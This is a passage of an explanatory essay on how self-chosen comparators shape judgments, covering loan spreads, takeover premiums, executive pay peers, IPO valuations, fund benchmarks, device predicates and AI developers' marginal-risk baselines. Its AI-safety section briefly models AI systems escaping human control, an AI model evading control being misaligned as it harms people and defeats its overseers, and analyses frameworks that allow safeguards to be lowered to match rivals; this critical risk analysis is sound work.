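| Bank and company agreed to smooth out changes in the spread | Only those with a new lead bank | 0.19 |
| The "new" loan was an amendment to the old one | Only term loans that began after the old one had ended | 0.20 |
| Rounding, or terms that nobody renegotiated, kept the spread the same | Only those with a changed spread | 0.17 |
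| Companies that borrow when spreads are high are riskier | Only those whose previous loan had itself refinanced an earlier one | 0.23 |

A company that chooses to borrow when rates are terrible may be in trouble, and its old spread would then be a real warning. But a company that borrowed because an earlier loan had run out did not choose the moment, so market conditions at the time reveal little about it. The old spread's pull on the new one was just as strong among these companies. Market conditions when companies last borrowed also did not reliably predict their later share returns or changes in their credit ratings.

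The pull varied in ways that fit anchoring. The coefficient was 0.33 when the previous loan was less than a year old, and it declined steadily as the gap between loans grew. It was 0.31 when the same bank led both loans, compared with 0.19 when the lead bank had changed.

Dougal and colleagues could not rule out loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes an equal gain. A finance director who used to pay 100 basis points may know that the market rate is now 150 and still fight hard against the increase because it feels like a loss. The old spread would then have changed the rate the director will accept without changing the director's estimate of the right one. The company would get the same discount either way, but better information about the market would correct only a mistaken estimate.

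Borrowers seem to have been pulled much more than lenders. The coefficient was 0.23 when the old spread was higher than the current prediction, so that the pull cost the borrower money, but only 0.04 when the old spread was lower and the pull cost the bank money. Experience may protect banks, since they price loans all the time and most companies borrow only occasionally. The imbalance also gives a bank a reason to mention the old spread when it was high and leave it out when it was low, although the records don't show who mentioned what.

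Competition among banks helps only the borrower. If an old rate leads a company to accept too high a spread, another bank can profit by offering a lower one, and the pull of old rates was weaker among companies that had dealt with more lead banks. If the spread is too low, no competitor has a reason to step in. Dougal and colleagues estimate that the typical loan of about $250 million may be mispriced by 15 basis points, or $375,000 a year. That is small for a loan of this size, but changes in covenants (conditions the borrower must meet) or fees did not reliably offset it.

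### Share-price peaks in takeover offers

When one company offers to buy another, the two sides often compare the offer with the target's highest share price of the past year. This 52-week high is accurate and easy to find in the financial press. But it is the highest of about 250 daily prices, so it does not represent the year's typical price, and the market has already moved away from it.

Baker, Pan and Wurgler (2012), in *The effect of reference point prices on mergers and acquisitions*, examined 7,020 offers made between 1984 and 2007. When the 52-week high was no more than 25% above the recent share price, a 10% higher high was associated with an offer about 3.3% higher. Beyond that range, each further 10% added only about 1% to the offer. As with the loans, deals clustered at the exact figure, with more offers matching the 52-week high than any other price relative to it and many others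 falling just above it.

The main rival explanation is that an old peak shows what the company could be worth again. Its managers may have since made mistakes that a new owner could correct, which would justify a higher offer. Baker and colleagues tested this by replacing the company's peak with the 52-week high of the whole stock market. A new owner can't return the whole market to its peak, yet offers were about 3.1% higher when the market peak was 10% higher.

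They also compared the peak with the 90th percentile of the target's share prices over the year, which the shares exceeded only a tenth of the time. This should be at least as good a guide as the peak to what the company had recently been worth. When the regression included both figures, the peak kept its influence and the 90th percentile had no detectable effect. Potential improvements may explain part of the result, but they don't explain why the single highest price matters so much.

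These results don't prove that bidders misjudge what a company is worth, because a bidder who considers the 52-week high irrelevant may still offer it if the target's shareholders care about it. An offer even slightly above that high was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to succeed than the size of the offer alone would suggest. Directors also have a reason to care, since shareholders might sue them for selling too cheaply and a price above the recent peak is easy to defend.

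Some of the shareholders' attachment may again be loss aversion. *Behavioral Aspects of Merger Decisions*, a study of US offers between 1990 and 2019, found that the average price shareholders had paid for their shares had its own effect on offers, about as large as that of the 52-week high. The price an owner paid years ago is poor evidence of a company's present value, but it determines whether the owner would be selling at a loss.

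Baker and colleagues calculate that, if the peak's influence is entirely arbitrary, it accounted for $116 billion of the premiums in 4,853 completed deals, or about $24 million per deal. The buyers' shareholders seem to have disapproved of offers that a distant peak had pushed up, since the buyer's share price reacted worse when those offers were announced.

People involved in takeovers also choose which true numbers to quote. Baker and colleagues observe that boards opposing a bid often say it is below the recent high, while boards in favour mention the high when the bid exceeds it. In 2007, the management of the cable company Cablevision wanted shareholders to accept $36.26 a share from the family that already controlled it. Management's presentation compared the bid favourably with several recent prices, including 52-week highs. When Microsoft offered $31 a share for Yahoo, journalists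 noted that the offer was 62% above the latest closing price but below the 52-week high of $34.08.

A board can also choose which past high to compare an offer with. If a share traded at $100 a month before the offer, the medians in Baker and colleagues' sample imply a high of about $108 over 13 weeks, $122 over a year and $135 over two years. The board could then defend accepting $115 by truthfully saying that it beats the 13-week high, or defend refusing it by truthfully saying that it falls short of the 52-week high. Offers in the sample cluster at the highs for all three periods, so each high seems to influence some deals. The data don't show who brought up the figure in each negotiation, or how many other figures they could have used.

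## Records of people choosing their own comparisons

Some disclosure rules require a company to name the companies it compares itself with. Researchers can then list the others it might have named and check whether its choices favored it. This is harder with takeover records, which don't show which other share prices a board could have quoted.

Records of people choosing their own comparisons can support three separate claims: that the speaker chose comparators more favourable than similar alternatives, that those comparators changed somebody's judgment, and that the judgment changed more than the information justified. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others, because an audience can recognise a flattering comparison and discount it, or can trust it for good reasons.

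### Peers for executive pay

Richard Grasso, a former chairman of the New York Stock Exchange, received a pay package of $187 million. The exchange set its executives' pay using a peer group that included financial companies many times its size but no other stock exchange. Its own pay consultant acknowledged that the group ignored the usual criteria. The choice was still defensible, because senior people did move between the exchange and such companies. Grasso's predecessor became chief executive of the insurer Aetna, and a later head of the exchange left to run Merrill Lynch, both of which were in the peer group.

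Faulkender and Yang (2010), in *Inside the black box*, describe this case and test how common such choices are. From December 2006, US regulators required listed companies to name any peers they used to set executive pay. Faulkender and Yang collected the first year's lists from 657 large and medium-sized companies. The average list had 18 names. They assumed that each company could have chosen from about 899 other members of two stock indexes, far more options than the rival with five fault rates had.

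Within the same industry, the median chosen peer paid its chief executive $6.2 million, compared with $4.5 million at the median company that wasn't chosen. Some of that gap is probably not strategic, because large companies choose large peers and pay more. Faulkender and Yang therefore estimated how likely each company was to choose each possible peer, given their industries, sizes, index membership and any executives who had moved between them. They then paired every chosen peer with the unchosen company that had the closest estimated likelihood of being chosen.

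The chosen peers still paid more than their matches. The gap was 10.7% at the median company but averaged 29.3% because some companies had very large gaps. The chosen peers usually paid more at 55% of companies and usually paid less at 35%.

Chief executives also earned about 0.58% more when the median pay among their company's chosen peers was 1% higher, after controlling for the company's size, performance and risk. The median pay at all companies of similar size in the same industry had no detectable effect once the regression included the chosen peers. If the link is causal, replacing the chosen peers with their matches would reduce the chief executive's pay by about 6% at the median company, or roughly $350,000 a year.

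The link between the chosen peers' pay and the chief executive's pay may not be causal. A board that has already decided to pay its chief executive $8 million can choose peers that make $8 million seem normal. The link held after controlling for the chief executive's previous pay, but that doesn't rule out a raise the board had already planned. In that case, the list persuaded shareholders or merely helped the directors justify their decision, and it didn't anchor the board.

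Bizjak, Lemmon and Nguyen (2011), in *Are all CEOs above average?*, also found that peer groups biased pay upward, especially at companies outside the S&P 500, although companies chose their peers largely for reasons that reflect the market for executives. They add that pay rises closed only about a third of the gap between a chief executive's pay and the peer group's, so boards evidently move toward the peer figure without treating it as a rule.

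Of the 429 companies in Faulkender and Yang's sample that disclosed a target, 58% aimed to pay exactly their peers' median, about 40% aimed above it, and about 2% aimed below it. If companies set targets this way, pay will rise even when they all choose their peers honestly.

### Talent as the innocent explanation

A company with an unusually able chief executive has to compete with employers that pay well, so it may be right to compare itself with them. Industry and size don't capture ability. Faulkender and Yang tested this explanation indirectly, by asking whether the slant was larger where the chief executive probably had more influence over the board. The table shows how much more the chosen peers paid than their matches at the median company in each group:

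| Characteristic | Gap where it applies | Gap elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Peer group of 16 or fewer companies | 18.9% | 5.7% |
| Chief executive in post for more than 5.5 years | 16.3% | 4.4% |
| Directors who sit on many other boards | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| Chief executive also chairs the board | 11.4% | 10.5% |

The differences for small peer groups and long-serving chief executives were statistically significant. The difference for busy directors was significant in dollars but not in percentages, and chairing the board mattered for salary and bonuses but not for total pay. Small groups are also easier to slant, because three highly paid peers are enough to control the median of a list of five, while it takes 16 in a list of 31.

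Albuquerque, De Franco and Verdi (2012), in *Peer Choice in CEO Compensation*, tested the talent explanation more directly. They split the slant into a part predicted by signs of talent, such as past performance and mentions in the business press, and a part predicted by signs of weak oversight, such as takeover defences. An increase of one standard deviation in the talent part went with up to $1,811,000 more pay, while the same increase in the weak-oversight part went with $184,000 more. The talent part also predicted better performance in later years, while the weak-oversight part predicted no improvement or a decline.

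These results make it hard to treat the whole slant as manipulation. But if takeover defences and board structure are poor measures of a chief executive's influence, the method will understate the self-serving part. A famous chief executive with a strong record may also have both more talent and more power over the directors, and the method would attribute much of the resulting pay to talent.

Faulkender and Yang's later study, *Is Disclosure an Effective Cleansing Mechanism?* (2012), followed 763 companies over four years. Most had chosen their 2006 peers before regulators announced the final disclosure rule that August, and so expected nobody to see their lists. The slant grew after the rule, as companies added peers with higher pay and dropped peers with lower pay, although it should have shrunk if embarrassment restrained them. Companies whose shareholders had complained about pay slanted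 their lists more than others did, both before and after the rule.

The slant grew mostly at companies with weaker oversight, such as those with large boards or few institutional shareholders. A larger slant also did not predict higher share returns relative to the rest of the industry, as it might have if the extra pay rewarded talent. That test isn't conclusive, because the share price may already have reflected the chief executive's talent. Albuquerque and colleagues confirm that the slant grew over time but attribute most of it to talent.

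Bizjak and colleagues had reported preliminary evidence that disclosure reduced the bias. Disclosure might instead increase it, because published lists show every board what other boards are doing. Companies with new chief executives fit that pattern, since in 2006 they slanted their peer groups much less than other companies did, and three years later they slanted them more.

Companies may since have lost some of their freedom to choose. Jochem, Ormazabal and Rajamani (2025), in *Why have CEO pay levels become less diverse*, report that differences in pay between chief executives have fallen steeply, and offer as one explanation that companies increasingly compare themselves with the peers in their industry that are closest in size. They link the change to compulsory disclosure combined with shareholder votes on pay, and to the influence of firms that advise shareholders on voting. Using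 the closest peers leaves companies less room to pick favourable ones, but it also makes each company's pay depend more on its peers' decisions.

Which way a company slants its comparisons depends on what it wants to prove. Faulkender and Yang cite Lewellen and colleagues (1996), who found that managers compared their company's share performance with low-return benchmarks, which made the company's results look better.

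### Comparable companies for new share offerings

A company selling shares to the public for the first time has no market price. The investment bank managing the sale (the underwriter) usually estimates one from similar companies that already trade. If those companies are valued at 20 times their annual earnings and the new company earns €10 million a year, the bank can value it at €200 million. The bank chooses which companies to use for the comparison. It usually earns more in fees if the offering raises more money, but it also wants investors to think they are getting a bargain.

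US offering documents don't reveal how banks value companies going public, but many European ones do. *The valuation of IPOs and its influence on a private firm's exit* (Signori, 2013) examines 348 offerings in France and Italy between 1999 and 2011. For each offering, it compares the bank's list of comparable companies with up to five alternative lists. Three came from a commercial database or statistical matching, and two from analysts who wrote about the company after the sale. The published version, *How do underwriters select peers when valuing IPOs?* (Paleari, Signori and Vismara, 2014), reports that the companies the banks chose had valuation ratios 13% to 38% higher than the alternatives.

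The banks did this mainly by leaving out cheap companies. The most highly valued company on a bank's list was usually valued about as highly as the top company on the alternative lists, but the cheapest company on the bank's list was much more expensive than the cheapest on the others. An investor might question a wildly overpriced comparator but is unlikely to notice that a cheap one is missing.

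For example, the Italian yacht maker Ferretti was priced at 40.4 times earnings. Its bank listed four comparable companies that averaged 50.7, which made Ferretti look about 20% cheaper. The companies suggested by a commercial database averaged about 23, which made Ferretti look over 75% more expensive. After the sale, the same bank published a research report with seven comparable companies. Four of them were new, and all four had lower price-to-earnings ratios than Ferretti.

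Across the whole sample, preliminary offer prices were about 5% below the average of the banks' own lists but 13% to 27% above the averages of the alternatives. (These gaps are differences in logarithms, which are roughly percentages.) The 5% discount disappeared when Signori used the median of a bank's list instead of the average.

Even if banks know these companies better than any algorithm does, their expertise can't easily explain why they change their lists of comparable companies so soon after a sale, as in Ferretti's case. In 99 cases, Signori compared a bank's list at the time of the sale with the list its own analyst published, on average, four months later. He valued both lists on the date of the sale so that market movements wouldn't distort the comparison, and the earlier lists still had ratios about 17% higher. Vismara and Paleari (2015), in *Changes in underwriters' selection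 of comparable firms pre- and post-IPO*, found that an average of three companies out of seven had changed.

Another innocent explanation is that young companies grow fast and deserve high valuations. Signori therefore repeated the statistical matching using only companies that had listed within the previous five years, and the overpricing remained.

Paleari, Signori and Vismara (2020), in *The Strategic Behaviour of Underwriters in Valuing IPOs*, found a larger slant for technology companies than for manufacturers. It is less obvious which companies are comparable to a technology company, so banks have more freedom to choose. In Signori's sample, the slant was about three points smaller when ten percentage points more of an offering was reserved for professional investors. That fits the idea that banks slant less when readers are more likely to notice. But banks with a larger market share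 slanted more, so fear of losing their reputation doesn't seem to have restrained them.

The lists' effect on investors is harder to establish, because everyone considering an offering saw the same list. The best evidence is Vismara and Paleari's report that shares in offerings with more slanted lists rose further on the first day of trading and performed worse in the long run. Early buyers therefore seem to have been too optimistic about these companies. The slanted lists may have caused that optimism, or banks may have found it easier to slant their lists when investors were already excited. Signori found larger slants during the technology boom of 1999 and 2000.

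Even if the lists did lead investors to overpay, the investors may not have given them too much weight. They would overpay just by treating a slanted list as a fair one.

### Last year's profit as the comparator

Companies reporting their quarterly profits compare them with the same quarter a year earlier. The earlier figure is fixed, but managers can choose whether to mention one-off gains or losses that affected it. Suppose a company made $12 million last year, including a one-off gain of $2 million from selling a building, and $11 million this year. If the announcement mentions the sale, readers can compare $11 million with an ordinary profit of $10 million and see growth. If last year's profit was instead $8 million after a one-off loss of $2 million, mentioning the loss would raise the fair comparison to $10 million. The manager therefore benefits from leaving it out and letting readers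 compare with $8 million.

Schrand and Walther (2000), in *Strategic Benchmarks in Earnings Announcements*, found that managers announcing earnings were more likely to mention the previous year's gains from selling property, plant and equipment than the losses. Mentioning a gain and omitting a loss both give readers the lowest available benchmark.

Mentioning a gain is often good practice because it explains why profits seem to have fallen, but a manager who only wanted to inform readers would mention losses as readily. Managers were also more likely to be selective when doing so kept results from looking disappointing. Schrand and Walther found some evidence that investors used the benchmark managers gave them, but none that managers took advantage of the resulting mispricing before the full accounts came out.

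*Investors' Evaluations of Strategic Prior-Period Benchmark Disclosures in Earnings Announcements* confirmed in an experiment that a clear description of last year's one-off gain or loss changes how people use last year's profit to judge this year's. The effect was probably unintentional and came from limits in people's memory of the earlier event. Investors who saw no mention of a loss had probably forgotten it rather than inferred that it was unimportant. This mistake differs from giving a number too much weight, and a reminder should help more than a warning about bias.

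Knowledgeable readers can supply some benchmarks themselves. In *Investors' Reactions to Management Guidance Forms*, an experiment on companies' profit forecasts, investors with little knowledge considered only the benchmark that the company stated, while those with more knowledge also used one that the forecast implied.

### Benchmarks that funds choose for themselves

Since 1993, US regulators have required investment funds to report their returns beside those of a market index, which serves as a benchmark, but funds have some choice of index. Sensoy (2009), in *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry*, found that almost a third of actively managed, diversified US share funds named an index that didn't match the kind of shares they held.

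A mismatch can arise innocently, since a manager who names the most famous index may just be following custom. The regulators used the S&P 500 as the example in their own instructions, and it was the benchmark for 38.7% of fund assets in 2020. Custom doesn't explain changes of benchmark so easily. According to Mullally and Rossi (2024), cited in *On the Role of Benchmarks for Retail Investors* (Eulenberg and Frey, 2025), funds with high fees, poor performance or departing investors tended to change their benchmarks. They often replaced indexes with ones that had lower past returns.

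Many funds also make their returns look better without changing the index, by comparing them with a version that leaves out dividends. If shares rise by 7% in a year and pay another 2% in dividends, a fund that earned 8% can truthfully say that the index rose by only 7%, although an investor who held the shares would have earned 9%.

In Sensoy's data, a fund that did well against its stated index attracted more money later, even after he controlled for measures that suited its style better. He concluded that these extra flows were unlikely to be a rational response to superior returns and that funds probably chose mismatched benchmarks to attract them. In Mullally and Rossi's study, funds took in more money after changing benchmarks but continued to do worse than similar funds. These findings support the view that funds chose favorable benchmarks, and also that investors acted on the comparisons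 and gained nothing from them. They can't show what investors were thinking, and some may have taken the stated index as an honest description of what the fund does.

### An experiment that changes only the benchmark

Eulenberg and Frey tested the effect of a benchmark by showing different people the same fund with different comparators. Their preregistered online experiment had 500 participants, after they excluded almost as many for failing attention or comprehension checks. Each person saw three years of returns for nine real US funds, forecast each fund's return for the following year and decided how much of 1,000 experimental units, worth £1, to invest in it. Some people saw a given fund alone. Others saw it beside an index that had done worse, or beside one that had done better. The average results were:

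| What participants saw | Forecast return of the fund | Units invested |
|---|---|---|
| Fund alone | 8.84% | 330 |
| Fund beside a weaker index | 9.08% | 353 |
| Fund beside a stronger index | 9.38% | 336 |

After adjusting for differences between the funds, Eulenberg and Frey found that the weaker index raised forecasts by 0.21 percentage points and investment by 22 units, or about 7%. The stronger index raised forecasts by 0.52 points but had no reliable effect on investment.

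The weaker index's effect is hard to defend as a reasonable inference. Participants knew that the funds held US shares and that the indexes covered large international companies, so beating the index was weak evidence of a manager's skill. If they had taken the index as a sign of how markets were doing overall, a weak one should have lowered their forecasts.

But ordinary anchoring doesn't explain it either, because the forecasts moved away from the weaker index. Eulenberg and Frey had predicted a contrast effect, in which a fund looks better beside a poor index and worse beside a good one, but the stronger index raised forecasts, as an anchor would. They suggest that participants may have been thinking wishfully, taking a weak index as proof that the fund was good and a strong one as a sign that it would catch up, though the experiment could not test this.

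People who forecast a return one percentage point higher invested about 20 units more. At that rate, the 0.21-point rise in forecasts accounts for only about 4 of the 22 extra units that the weaker index attracted. The true share may be larger, because forecasts are a noisy measure of what people expect, but higher expectations still don't seem to explain most of the effect. The weaker index apparently made the same expected return look more worth buying, much as an older model's 8% error rate could make a hospital reviewer more willing to accept 3%.

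Experience with investing did not obviously protect people. The weaker index raised investment by 38 units among people who had owned shares and by 12 units among those who hadn't, though the smaller increase could have been due to chance. The effect may require a large contrast between indexes. In an earlier run with another 500 people, participants could not tell the weaker indexes from the stronger ones, so Eulenberg and Frey chose more extreme indexes for the second run. A fund manager with dozens of indexes to choose from can also pick an extreme one.

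### Approval by comparison with an earlier device

Investors and directors can ignore a comparator, but in the main US route to market for moderate-risk medical devices, comparison with an existing device is the legal test. The route is called 510(k), after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer chooses a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The Food and Drug Administration can reject the manufacturer's comparison.

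As with a limit on marginal risk, the choice of comparator can change the threshold without any anchoring. Suppose a reviewer would accept a failure rate of up to 2% if there were no predicate. If the manufacturer selects a predicate that fails 4% of the time, a new device that fails 3.5% of the time is safer than the predicate and can pass. The reviewer's own 2% limit doesn't apply, because the law requires a comparison with the predicate.

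Small differences can also accumulate, since a device cleared this way can become the predicate for the next one. If tests are too imprecise to detect a failure rate 5% higher than the predicate's, ten successive devices could each pass as equivalent even though the last failed about 63% more often than the original.

A recall doesn't necessarily disqualify a predicate. The law rules out a device that the Food and Drug Administration has removed from the market or that a court has found to be adulterated or misbranded. But manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily, so a company may be able to base its application on a device with a known fault. Whether the new device shares that fault then depends on how closely the reviewer examines the reason for the recall. A close resemblance to the predicate helps the application but also makes a shared fault more likely.

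## Comparison models and baselines in AI safety decisions

AI developers also choose a comparator when they decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. Most leading companies publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply to a model that has them. Many of these frameworks rely on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds relative to a baseline. An AI developer can usually pick this baseline itself, whereas a device manufacturer needs a regulator to accept its predicate.

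Nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe, because such events are rare, but testers can compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call the approach sensible in general. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) prefers it for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than dangers that AI would create, such as a rogue AI system.

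### One model and four true baselines

Williams and colleagues list four possible baselines: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date (a world without modern AI, if the date is early enough), the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

Suppose testers find that novices who use a new model break into a practice computer network in 24% of attempts. The developer's rule allows a release if the model adds no more than 5 percentage points to the baseline success rate. All the baseline figures in this imaginary example are accurate:

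| Baseline | Success rate | Added by the new model | Highest rate the rule allows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices without modern AI | 4% | 20 points | 9% | Fails |
| Novices with a human expert's help | 30% | −6 points | 35% | Passes |
| Novices with the developer's previous model | 22% | 2 points | 27% | Passes |
| Novices with a competitor's model | 27% | −3 points | 32% | Passes |

The model and the 5-point limit are the same in every row, yet the highest success rate the rule allows ranges from 9% to 35%.

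Relative figures can make the difference look larger or smaller. The new model's 24% is six times the rate without AI, but only 9% higher than the previous model's rate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) reduce the choice of baseline to two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming people have only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, which in the example means the competitor's. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' frameworks and found that developers were inconsistent about which type they meant.

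Both types of baseline are reasonable. A post-AI baseline shows how much difference one more release would make today, while a pre-AI baseline shows how much danger AI has added in total. A company could use the first to decide about a release and still need the second to know whether the overall situation had become intolerable.

A company that chooses a post-AI baseline still has to decide whether the baseline should include its own earlier models or only those of competitors, and whether it should include models that competitors are expected to release (*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). If the baseline includes future models, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

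### When the baseline is part of the rule

The baseline can change the decision even if nobody in the example is biased, just as the choice of predicate can change the decision about a medical device.

If a rule set a fixed limit of 15% on the success rate, a new model with a rate of 24% would fail, whatever the competitor's rate. Quoting the competitor's 27% in the developer's summary could help the new model only if the reviewer had to judge what success rate is tolerable and the figure anchored that judgment.

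Anchoring and the marginal rule need different solutions. Teaching reviewers about anchoring wouldn't change the total risk that a marginal rule allows. Replacing that rule with a fixed limit would stop the baseline from changing how much risk is allowed, but a quoted reference number could still affect a reviewer's estimate of a risk that tests measure poorly.

Human baselines can have both problems, because "human performance" might mean that of an average volunteer or a leading specialist. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that human baselines need to be more rigorous and more transparent for comparisons with AI to be meaningful.

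A case in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), about software that helps officials evaluate bids for contracts, illustrates the difficulty. The task has no agreed right answers, so the case compares teams of one person and an AI with teams of two people on 200 synthetic bids. The AI–human teams' rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2% lower, and the case's conclusion is that the new system is no worse than the old one and slightly better.

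That difference is too small to support the word "better". If each arrangement gave inconsistent decisions about 10% of the time and the results were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend almost 6 points either way. Consistency is also an incomplete measure of safety, since two evaluators can agree on the wrong bid. The comparison would reassure an official who already trusted the two-person system without showing whether that trust was justified.

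### What companies say about their competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The provisions at that time were:

| Company | How other models could affect its decisions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
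| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It might adjust security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | A model met the critical threshold only if the harm would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considered what the model added to available tools, including models anyone could download |
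| Amazon | It considered what the model added to public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

These provisions vary widely. Anthropic and OpenAI described circumstances in which they might reduce safeguards. Amazon said little about other models, and Williams and colleagues infer only that its "existing tools" might include them. So although six of thirteen frameworks mention the idea, this doesn't mean that six companies planned to match their least careful rival.

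Most of the provisions were fairly new. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, mentioned loosening restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with government authorities. Its October 2024 version introduced the broader provision. OpenAI's first framework had no such provision, but its second, in April 2025, included a section on marginal risk. Google DeepMind moved partly in the opposite direction. In February 2025 it said that its adoption of some safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, and in September it removed that statement.

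OpenAI's change has conditions that readers of news coverage could miss. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The text that Williams and colleagues quote requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce that it is lowering them. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

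### The case for matching a less careful rival

Anthropic reasoned that it would add little to the risk once a rival had released a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. OpenAI argued that a rival's release would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. If criminals can already get the help they want elsewhere, refusing to help them may use up a company's time and money without making anyone safer. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies also worry about falling behind competitors that spend less on safety, although this concern does not appear in any of the frameworks.

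The argument holds only if several things are true. First, the company must know that the rival's model is as capable as its own and less well protected. Companies find it hard to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards while still unsure whether the model had reached the threshold that required them. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a separate threshold, for AI that can do AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

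A rival's safeguards are even harder to judge from outside, because companies keep some of them confidential and testers may not notice others. Competitive pressure makes it more tempting to overestimate a rival's capabilities or underestimate its safeguards, and a company that makes either mistake will wrongly conclude that it can lower its own safeguards.

Even with perfect information, lowering safeguards leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues give three:

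- Criminals must know that the rival's model can help them.
- They must be able to switch to it easily.
- They must gain nothing from using both models together.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. A criminal may prefer a famous model to an obscure one with weaker safeguards, or use each model for the steps it does best.

The number of ordinary users matters more for accidents, since accidents don't require a criminal. Suppose two companies' models each handle 100 million conversations a month. One model gives dangerous medical advice once in 100,000 conversations, or 1,000 times a month, and the other does so once in a million, or 100 times a month. If the more careful company lowers its safeguards to its rival's level, its model will be no worse than the baseline, which is the rival's model, but the combined monthly total will rise from 1,100 to 2,000.

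Risks from models acting on their own can also add up. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the probability that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

The case for a competitor baseline is therefore strongest for misuse, when a widely known and equally capable model is already freely available. It is much weaker for accidents and loss of control, and a company that used one baseline for all three would hide that difference.

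### Risk that nobody counts as their own

*Marginal Risk is BS*, a LessWrong post, argues that marginal risk should not be an accepted concept because it justifies unacceptable risks. The post originally argued that because there are only three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total risk.

A commenter replied with a counterexample in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, so the chance of disaster is 89.28%. With two developers it would be 86.4%. The third adds 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total. The post's author agreed that the original calculation was too naive, but the exchange also includes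 the objection that the counterexample ignores how much easier it might be for fewer developers to coordinate.

The counterexample corrects the post's arithmetic but strengthens its complaint. Each of the three developers can truthfully say that it adds 2.88 points to the risk the other two have already created. These contributions total 8.64 points, leaving more than 80 points of risk that no developer counts as its own.

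Meta's threshold has the same weakness. If two equally capable models could each enable an attack, removing one would still leave the attack possible, so neither is essential. Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have become ill without it, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. The researchers suggest that AI companies could face similar claims, particularly if they had recognised a risk and then weakened their safeguards because a competitor had weakened its own.

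### How small increases add up

If reviewers compare each new model with the previous one, small permitted increases in risk compound, as they can when each medical device is compared with an earlier one. Suppose a company may release a model that is up to 10% riskier than its predecessor, and it uses the full allowance every time. After eight releases, the risk is 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14 times its original level, although no reviewer has seen an increase of more than 10%.

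With a fixed baseline, the same 10% limit would have allowed the first release and blocked the second, which would have been 21% riskier than the original. Lowering the limit without fixing the baseline only slows the increase in risk. At 5% per release, the risk doubles after 15 releases instead of eight.

Comparing new models with competitors' models can make risk increase much faster. Suppose three companies each release two models a year. If each model may be 10% riskier than the same company's previous one, risk can more than double in four years, after eight releases. If each may instead be 10% riskier than the riskiest model on the market, every company's releases can raise the baseline for the others. Together they make eight releases in 16 months, so risk can more than double in that time.

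Williams and colleagues call this gradual accumulation a "boiling frog" dynamic, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water heating up. Alaga and Chen warn that each model could seem acceptable on its own while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers use different baselines, and that if these keep shifting, total risk could rise undetected.

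The calculation shows what such rules would permit, but actual risk could differ. A company might use none of its allowance, or improve its safeguards faster than its models' capabilities grow. Somebody would have to measure risk against a fixed starting point to find out how it had changed.

Safety standards could also fall suddenly. If companies may match their rivals' safeguards, the least responsible company can set the baseline for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer doesn't prevent this by itself. If a rival's safeguards block 50% of dangerous requests, a company whose safeguards block 99% could drop to 51% and still keep the promise. Preventing such a drop therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, which is the hardest one to check.

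Comparison with competitors doesn't always have this effect. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art, so one company's improvements raise the standard for the next. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had killed more people.

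### Changes to the frameworks in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 3.4, the current text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other companies do from more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally, but in some cases it promises to follow them if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

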